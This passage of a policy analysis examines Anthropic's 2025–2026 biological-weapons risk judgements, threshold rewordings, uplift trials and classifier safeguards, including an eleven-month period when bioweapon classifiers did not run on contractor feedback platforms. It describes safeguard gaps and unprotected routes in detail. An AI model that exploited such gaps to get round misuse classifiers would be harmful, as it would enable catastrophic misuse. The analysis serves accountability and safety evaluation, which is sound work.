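The ratio also depends on how the graders award marks. If Deloitte had given everybody ten extra points for easy steps, scores of 25% and 63% would have become 35% and 73%, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 2.1 even though the model had helped just as much. Deloitte updated its rubric between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and this may have had a similar effect, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio dropped from about 2.1 to 1.53 under the new version. Anthropic left the cut-off at 2.8, but a fixed cut-off means little if the scoring changes. If the update reduced Claude Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the old rubric would have given about 3.5, well above the cut-off. Nothing suggests that Deloitte changed the rubric to lower the ratio, and Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway.

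Anthropic keeps the rubric private. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was justified, but pointed out that details such as the range of possible scores would not help an attacker. They also questioned Anthropic's description of SecureBio's virology test as saturated, by which Anthropic meant only that its models had passed the expert average. The best score on record was still below 50%, so the test could still measure how quickly models were improving. Even so, Ho and Berg thought the tests made the danger plausible enough to justify Anthropic's decision.

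### Less caution elsewhere

Anthropic was less demanding with Claude Sonnet 4, which it released on the same day under ASL-2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so neither result ruled out the need for ASL-3. Anthropic noted that the model scored below 80%, the level that would have shown ASL-3 was needed. This was the wrong comparison, because Anthropic's policy requires it to show that a model is safely below the threshold.

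Better evidence for Claude Sonnet 4 came from the planning trial, where its ratio was 1.70, and from Deloitte's specialists, who saw some improvement but judged it too small to increase harm. But the trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. The company planned more tests and did not expect them to change its conclusion. It may well have been right, but it gave Claude Sonnet 4 more benefit of the doubt than it gave Claude Opus 4.

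When Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model, it also had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Its evidence was fairly thin. One outside expert questioned versions of the model for two days and thought it unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. On a set of creative biology questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, compared with 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while SecureBio's researchers guessed that human experts would score about 10%. Anthropic had no firm cut-off for this test and called the result weak evidence. It also warned that models could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small improvements. On four of six computational tasks, all the models scored clearly below the line for ruling out ASL-4.

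A model would need to be much more capable to help a state programme than to help a novice with a science degree, so the conclusion that Claude Opus 4 was "still far" from ASL-4 is believable. But Anthropic would have to rely more on this kind of evidence as models improved, and by 2026 it was relying on a judgement that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons.

### How much the caution cost

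Anthropic seems to have shifted the burden of proof with Claude Opus 4, because it accepted the consequences of a high rating without waiting for evidence that the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the decision that way to TIME, saying that if Anthropic was unsure whether it could rule out the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

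However, Anthropic had decided on the safeguards before it had the final results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to use them on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start learning how to improve them. Claude Opus 4 would probably have had much the same launch even if the trial had given a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.5. The decision is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how Anthropic responds to an ambiguous test.

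The safeguards also placed a fairly light burden on Anthropic and its customers. The new classifiers blocked only a narrow range of material, at first all about biological weapons, and Anthropic expected them to add only moderately to the computing needed to run the model. Vetted customers could get exemptions. In its policy, Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees, and it counted 5.2%. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. There is no sign that the safeguards delayed the release.

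Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Perrigo reported that Anthropic saw its policy as an incentive to finish safeguards in time, because it could lose customers if unfinished safeguards blocked a release. If the policy works that way, a launch without delay is a success. Early preparation reduces F, the loss from a false alarm, so extra safeguards are justified at a lower probability of danger.

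The Claude Opus 4 decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure than a decision about a model that it could not show was below the capability threshold and whose safeguards were unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to that situation, but Anthropic found that it was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's decisions on o3 and ChatGPT agent followed a similar pattern, but Anthropic has a better explanation for treating its two models differently. On the same rubric, the uplift ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, and outside testers noticed the difference.

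Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 without the classifiers also suggests that the safeguards' drawbacks were not negligible. The classifiers were working on launch day and Anthropic could have applied them to both models, but it chose not to, presumably because false alarms and extra computing mattered in a widely used product.

If Anthropic had not had its safeguards ready, its policy would still have let it release a model with temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as sending questions in a risky field to a weaker model. If several measures were good enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers. It would withdraw a model only if none of them worked, which it considered unlikely.

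### Promises changed before the launch

Anthropic revised its policy twice in the two months before the release, each time removing or narrowing a promise. On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote about one of these revisions in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Lovely, this meant describing both the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the promised warning tests.

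A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed how its levels worked in October 2024. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both statements are accurate, but they don't fully answer the complaint, because the thresholds are short descriptions and Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the tests. It did so on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before the launch, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels and that reviewing all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards made more sense.

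The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic states in the changelog at the end of the policy that it had decided not to keep the commitment. But in its web summary of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes the new promise to review the thresholds and omits the commitment it replaced. When Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could drop it without public scrutiny, the spokesperson objected that changes follow a defined process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The process is Anthropic's own, though it does prevent casual changes.

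The later revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, and made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, which could be many people at an AI company.

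Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It argued in its changelog that models at this level did not warrant protection against such insiders, because the danger it was concerned about depended on many people having access to an unguarded model. A thief who kept a private copy would not create that situation, but one who sold or published the weights would, and Anthropic could not then recall them.

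*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the company was meeting a commitment that remained in its policy, to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. The post argued that these had to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The May revision excuses Anthropic from protecting against those teams only if an "insider" can be someone at another company. The footnote qualifies the words "internal employees", which suggests that it covers only Anthropic's own staff.

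The timing of the May revision is the best evidence of release pressure in this case. Earlier that month, while Anthropic was still finalising its safeguards, Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." Anthropic may have discovered late that it could not meet the original wording, or it may have noticed that the wording was stricter than the threat required. Under its policy, the ASL-3 requirements applied as soon as it could no longer rule out the danger. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic reached that point and whether its security met the original wording on that day.

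## Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5 falls short of its novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic had earlier argued that its best models were too weak to help a novice make a known weapon, but by 2026 it assumed that they could and applied safeguards on that basis. It then had to decide whether they could replace the rare experts needed to create a new weapon. In June 2026, two weeks after rewording its threshold for such weapons, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of it.

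### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. GovAI explains that under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide safeguards "unilaterally".

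Anthropic also now puts less weight on tests that rule a threshold in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk that takes safeguards into account. It publishes this assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months and updates it between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic must still state whether a model has crossed each threshold, but its policy doesn't specify in advance any test or score that would settle this for biology.

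A good argument for this approach is that a well-protected model above a threshold may be less dangerous than a poorly protected one just below it, and a pass-or-fail system can't account for that. But version 3 also dropped the 2025 rule that treated unresolved doubt as a reason for safeguards, which Anthropic had cited for protecting Claude Opus 4. The policy now commits Anthropic to delaying a model only in circumstances involving AI that could automate AI research. Mowshowitz described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle, and complained that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

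Version 3 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons and is nearly the same as the 2025 threshold for ASL-3 (significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds), but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and if a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry, which requires a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

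### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

In November 2025, under the old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold for substantially helping a state weapons programme. Some of the evidence on this model and its successors came from a trial in which people used a model to write laboratory plans in virology, and graders counted the critical failures in each plan. Anthropic reported an average of 5.6 critical failures per plan with Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of a later system card. A companion summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the averages for the next two models as 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview.

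Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, averaging more critical failures. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful for this task, or its group may have contained weaker participants. If chance can move the average by a whole failure, the improvement of 1.3 between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview isn't very strong evidence of progress. A plan with four critical failures would not work as written, but that isn't very reassuring, because the count doesn't show how long a competent team would need to find and fix them.

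Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic judged under version 3. In April 2026 the company gave it to a small number of partners instead of the public, because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Experts who questioned it about biology gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and none gave it the top rating. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross CB-2, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. The company also acknowledged that the model had saturated many of its most objective tests, and that its own conclusions increasingly relied on subjective judgement.

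### New wording for CB-2

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that under "a very literal reading" of CB-2's original wording, the model and many others already gave significant help to the relevant groups, because they made experts more productive. It argued that the danger it had in mind was instead a major change in what attackers could do, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert might give them, and said it would probably revise the policy. The revised wording took effect on 26 May in version 3.3, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps it.

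| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model must do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the team achieves | Makes or obtains the weapon and uses it | Completes the whole process, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
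| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic described the change as "a clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.8, but wrote in its list of policy updates that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected to calling the change a clarification, saying that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross and further weakened the policy. He also criticised the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle worth measuring.

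Mowshowitz is right about the main change, because help that makes experts faster or more likely to succeed no longer counts, however large it is. "Strictly" goes too far, since the new wording also covers weapons less destructive than those the old wording covered. But overall the threshold became harder to reach, and Anthropic changed it after a model had met its literal wording. To Anthropic's credit, it announced the problem and its likely solution in April, and printed the old and new wording side by side. Crossing CB-2 would not have barred a release, so Anthropic did not need the change to release a model.

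Opus 4.8 was the first model Anthropic judged under the new wording, and the company ran no trials with people for it. It reasoned that the model was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which had already fallen short of the threshold. This is a sensible way to save effort if the earlier judgement was sound, although Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on a few automated measures. Mythos 5 was more capable than either model, so Anthropic needed new evidence.

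### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 without much argument. The model scored 56% on SecureBio's virology test, well above the experts' average. It also exceeded Anthropic's 80% mark on one of two long virology tasks and scored 77% on the other.

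The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Anthropic formed six teams of two, each pairing a PhD biologist with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on closely related subjects, and the other three were general microbiologists. The teams had 16 hours with the model to work out how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease.

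Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. If the teams' 16 hours count as two working days, they worked about 36 times as fast.

Six teams is a tiny sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for specialists, at least on this task. If a specialist team would normally beat a generalist team four times out of five, and the scores of both kinds of team follow bell curves of the same width, generalists would take the top two places only about 2% of the time. The result doesn't show that generalists did better, since they would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) if both groups were equally good with the model. But CB-2 doesn't require generalists to do better, and it matters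 more whether specialists kept a large advantage.

The comparison was also stricter than the threshold. A model meets CB-2 if a team using it can do work that would require a leading specialist if no AI better than the models of 2023 were available. In the plant exercise, the specialists had Mythos 5 too. Generalists who can keep up with specialists when both use the model would presumably do at least as well against specialists without it.

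However, no team worked without the model, so perhaps the specialists would have had little advantage on this task even without it. Graders estimated the 72.5 days, and nobody timed a team doing the work by hand. Differences in skill between the language-model experts could also have affected the ranking. Nobody tested the teams' written strategies in a laboratory.

Anthropic's trial on catastrophic biological scenarios gave a more reassuring result. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models, wrote plans with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but when Anthropic tested the plans, all of them had critical gaps. With only five teams, the result is very uncertain. If every team had a 45% chance of writing a plan without critical gaps, all five would still fail about 5% of the time. The trial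 also didn't compare these teams with one led by a world-class specialist. If such a team's first plan would usually have critical gaps too, the failures don't show that the model is a poor substitute for the specialist.

In a separate trial on novel chemical weapons, seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the internet group but gave no scores, so readers cannot tell whether "significant" meant statistically significant or large.

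Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, to run two automated tests of biological design skills, using unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. One test compared Mythos 5 with 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. The model did better than three-quarters of them at designing sequences and better than 90% at predicting results, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. On the other test, it stayed accurate when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, which had made earlier models perform worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

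Neither test could have established whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached the threshold. Anthropic described the skills the tests measure as necessary but not sufficient for designing something dangerous. Every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had exceeded the mark Anthropic set for the second test, and Anthropic had no human scores on that test for comparison.

The specialists who questioned the model agreed more than these mixed results might suggest. They described it as the strongest they had tested, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. They also found that it proposed complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, gave optimistic plans that it then had to retract, and recovered badly when they pointed out its mistakes. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried on anyway.

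### Accelerating experts without replacing them

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It placed the model "near the border" and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

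Under the February wording, that last finding would have come close to putting Mythos 5 over the threshold. A model crossed the old threshold if it could "significantly help" teams backed by experts, and in June Anthropic wrote that an unprotected Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company could still have argued that the weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, or that it had always meant more than acceleration. Under the new wording, Anthropic did not have to make either argument about a model it considered dangerous.

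The distinction between accelerating experts and replacing them matters because it affects how many groups a model helps. A model that replaces a rare specialist makes novel weapons possible for groups that could never have recruited one, while acceleration helps only the much smaller number of groups that already have specialists. But those groups are also the most likely to succeed. Even without replacing anyone, a model that raises a team's chance of success from 5% to 20% quadruples the danger from that team.

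Anthropic decided that the model could not replace specialists mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor strategic judgement. The first reason is more persuasive, because reviewers noticed the weakness in several separate exercises and the CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. The second matters less if the team can supply some of the judgement itself. Anthropic noted that people needed expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from speculation, but the team described in the threshold includes recent PhDs from top programmes. In the plant exercise, biologists working outside their speciality seem to have made that distinction well enough.

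Some of Anthropic's other reasons fit the threshold poorly. Anthropic pointed out that getting the best scientific work from a model still takes considerable scientific and technical skill, and that performance falls quickly without it. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary user would get much help, but a team with millions of dollars could hire people with those skills. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it could not check in practice whether the model's designs would work, but this leaves the model's capability uncertain rather than showing that it is low. Under the 2025 rule, such uncertainty would have counted in favour of stronger safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to treat a model close to a threshold as over it.

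Anthropic did have good grounds for discounting impressive results from short exercises. It has seen models do better on well-defined software tests than in everyday engineering, and it expects the same in biology. Two days of written work on one problem is much less demanding than designing, testing, producing and using a new weapon. The threshold requires a model to supply the missing expertise for that whole process, so Anthropic's conclusion is defensible under the threshold's wording. But that wording also makes the threshold very difficult to cross on the available evidence, because a serious weakness at any one stage keeps a model below it, and no ethical test can cover all the stages together.

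The judgement made little practical difference, because Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology, broadly as its own plan required for a model that had crossed CB-2. It mattered mainly for Anthropic's recommendation to the industry. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, it would have had difficulty claiming to meet the standard it recommended to other developers. It admitted that a determined and sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, although it did not think states were making this a priority. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, and promised more detail in the Risk Report it published in August.

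### The biology block and its loosening

In its public announcements, Anthropic sounded more worried about the model's dangers than a finding of "not crossed" would suggest. In its launch post, it wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", and in August it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Neither statement contradicts the CB-2 judgement, which concerns a particular kind of help.

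Because of that worry, Fable 5 passed almost all biology queries to a weaker model at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of questions that triggered the switch "sometimes comically" broad, and many biologists complained.

Release pressure partly caused the block. Anthropic said it had focused on making the classifiers robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to make them more precise later. It said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. So the company did hurry, but it did so by blocking legitimate requests from biologists and patients rather than by accepting more risk of misuse. This is much better than releasing a model with narrow safeguards and widening them afterwards. It also suited Anthropic commercially, because most customers don't need help with biology and could start paying for the model immediately.

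On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, help students, and support doctors with more of their clinical work. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers could not use it for much of their work. Opus 5 is weaker and has less of the advanced ability that the block was meant to restrict, but it is not harmless, and Anthropic treats it as CB-1.

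Anthropic reported that the change cut switches to the weaker model by 85%, but it gave no comparable figure for the risk. It wrote only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Without knowing how often harmful requests got past the old and new versions, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or partly just more lenient. The kinds of questions Anthropic chose to allow suggest that accuracy improved, because a question about a blood test, for example, is easy to distinguish from weapons research.

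### Mythos 5.1 and the proposal for warning levels

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. It again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards.

Outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three had assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts, and warned that such slow exercises could become impractical as models improve faster. They also found no new automated test for CB-2 since the Opus 4.8 card in May.

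The reviewers suspected that one of the existing tests understated the model's ability. People taking the sequence-design test had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing but could process only a million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), which cost customers about $50. The reviewers estimated that a suitable scientist is paid $150 to $250 an hour and that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A comparison can be fair without equal spending, since an attacker cares about what can be done and not whether a model is cheaper than a scientist. But models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a low token limit is a poor way to measure the most this model can do. The reviewers suggested raising the limit or showing how scores change as it rises.

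The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, though it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as its ability to act on its own. Hiring specialists to question a model is useful, but they do not decide what their findings mean for the threshold. The reviewers thought an outside body should at least see all the unpublished evidence and publish its own conclusions. That would be particularly valuable here because the decision depends heavily on how Anthropic weighs expert opinions that outsiders cannot read in full.

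A proposal published after the Mythos 5 decision would change the thresholds. According to the proposal, the current system has a built-in bias towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. A developer needs evidence covering nearly the whole process of making a weapon to show that a model has crossed it, but needs to find only one missing or uncertain part to show that it hasn't.

The author would keep CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them, linked to results a company can measure. One level might depend on how much time a model saves in an uplift trial, and another on how often a human expert has to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to particular safeguards at each level, so incomplete evidence would lead to more protection and the company would have to justify doing nothing.

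If Anthropic had agreed beforehand to treat a tenfold saving of time as a warning, the plant exercise would have triggered it and made the new biology classifiers mandatory instead of voluntary. But the proposal does not say where the levels should be, and a level set too low would soon stop distinguishing between advanced models. A measure of time saved would also be only as reliable as the graders' estimate of how long the work takes without AI. Still, the original wording of CB-2 could have served as something like an intermediate level, since it covered significant help to expert teams. Anthropic decided that this wording covered too many models and replaced it with a higher threshold, though it could have kept both.

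In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with a new system card, and again reserved the less restricted version for approved users. On its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it acknowledged that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks". Anthropic has also found that Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model, does not reach its higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This is harder to determine for the Mythos models, because Mythos 5 was already near the threshold in June and Anthropic can detect its main remaining weaknesses, in originality and judgement, only by asking experts. Each new version therefore needs fresh trials with people. If the groups are as small as those in June, a modest improvement could take a model across the threshold without anyone being able to tell.

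## Anthropic's 2026 risk ratings and a gap in its safeguards

If a developer can show that a model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, the quality of its safeguards doesn't matter much. Once the developer accepts that the model might be dangerous, as Anthropic has with its stronger models since Claude Opus 4, the case for release depends on the safeguards working. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted four companies in this position on biological risks. Its author thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not enough for a complete safety case.

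This kind of argument can fail in a way that testing the safeguards will not reveal. Suppose, with invented figures, that classifiers stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, leaving 1% of the original risk. If 2% of attackers can reach the model by a route with no classifiers, the remaining risk is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%. The unprotected route triples the remaining risk, even though the classifiers work as well as before.

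### The February rating

In February, Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) under version 3 of its policy. It rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It applied this rating both to the risk its models added on top of other developers' models and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It rated the risk from novel weapons higher, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

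Anthropic did not base its rating for known weapons on weak test results. Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, scored 91% on one of the long virology tasks, above that task's 80% threshold for needing ASL-3 safeguards. It also beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic used and scored 48% on SecureBio's virology test, more than twice the expert average.

Anthropic had not repeated its weapons-planning trial for Opus 4.6, and instead used the figures for Claude Opus 4 from the previous May. It now reserves such expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could decide whether a model needs ASL-3. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, because Opus 4.6 would have had ASL-3 safeguards whatever the result. But it meant that nobody had measured how much Opus 4.6 could help a novice, and therefore how much harm might follow if the safeguards failed. Anthropic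 acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about the real risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

The low rating therefore depended on several assumptions about the safeguards, including that people who could use the models without classifiers had good reasons to do so. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had described vetting these users by hand, looking at their organisation's legitimacy and information security. By February 2026, the users without classifiers included up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances on isolated networks.

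Anthropic also assumed that it would learn of any widely available universal jailbreak. It paid outside researchers up to $45,000 for finding one, and more than 100 took part in a typical month. It hired firms to watch for jailbreaks on the dark web, but gave less priority to running slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, a method it hadn't found "actionable enough". It also assumed that most thieves could not steal the models' weights, though this assumption excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers.

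The researchers looking for jailbreaks tested whether they could bypass the classifiers that were running, but they could not tell whether Anthropic was running classifiers everywhere it thought it was.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers, which helps Anthropic improve the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations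 with the models.

Outside vendors had screened these people, and Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with only basic technical training. While Anthropic was vetting its roughly ten thousand commercial exemptions, about five times as many people had similar freedom, and Anthropic had not noticed.

A second, smaller failure involved the same platforms. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

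### What the search could find

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the longer gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the human users had written during those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, leaving 62 transcripts from neither source.

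Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate exercises. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single case. If Claude Sonnet 5 would catch a given harmful conversation 80% of the time, it would have a 1 in 5 chance of missing the only one, compared with about 3 in 10,000 of missing all of five separate ones. The sample of 30 was also small. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of that size would still have contained none of them about one time in 20. The transcripts are also hard to judge, since the people writing them were supposed to ask for harmful things.

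The point about short conversations has some merit. OpenAI similarly argued, for ChatGPT agent, that an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was less convinced, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems that a single conversation could solve. That seems right for somebody who already has most of the skills, but a novice would get stuck much more often and would probably leave a longer record of conversations.

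### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic admitted in August that its first report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic thought this gap had probably done no harm, but it raised the rating mostly because the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thought this was the right thing to worry about, and found a rating of low but not negligible reasonable for now.

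The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called the change "a quiet retroactive downgrade". "Quiet" seems a little harsh, because Anthropic gave the dates and the numbers and said that its earlier rating was wrong. Most news coverage did lead with a different rating, though, for the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

The size of the change is harder to judge because, as Mowshowitz complained, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic did give rough odds for novel weapons. By Mowshowitz's account, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the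 range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates he reports.

The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. In February Anthropic had cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a 0.2% annual chance of another loss that size is an expected loss of $32 billion a year. That figure covers the whole danger, not just the part Anthropic's models add, but it means a "low" risk can still justify very expensive precautions. Mowshowitz thought some of the odds were too low, especially for accidental release, and pointed out that an attempt's chance of success depends on how much AI helps.

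Anthropic's February rating was too low, and the company later corrected it. Anthropic had assessed the routes to its models that it knew about and assumed that the list was complete, a mistake unrelated to cut-offs or significance tests. Mistakes of this kind nearly always make a model look safer than it is, because a forgotten route adds to the risk. Even a developer acting in good faith can therefore publish ratings that are too low on average, unless it adds a margin for things it hasn't thought of. The August rating includes such a margin, and the February one apparently did not include enough.

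Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error. Mowshowitz noted that the company revealed a lot it did not have to disclose, and The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That could mean that rivals have no such gaps, haven't looked for them, or have kept quiet. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones.

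The timing reflects less well on Anthropic. In April 2026, in its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", according to the online summary *CB Threat Models*, although it thought the model had probably reached CB-1. Anthropic closed the gap that month but did not publish the report until August. In between, it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose release also depended on safeguards. Anthropic had good reason not to disclose the gap before closing it, but that reason no longer applied when it launched those models.

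### Outside reviews

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one for the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should request one at least for the next report.

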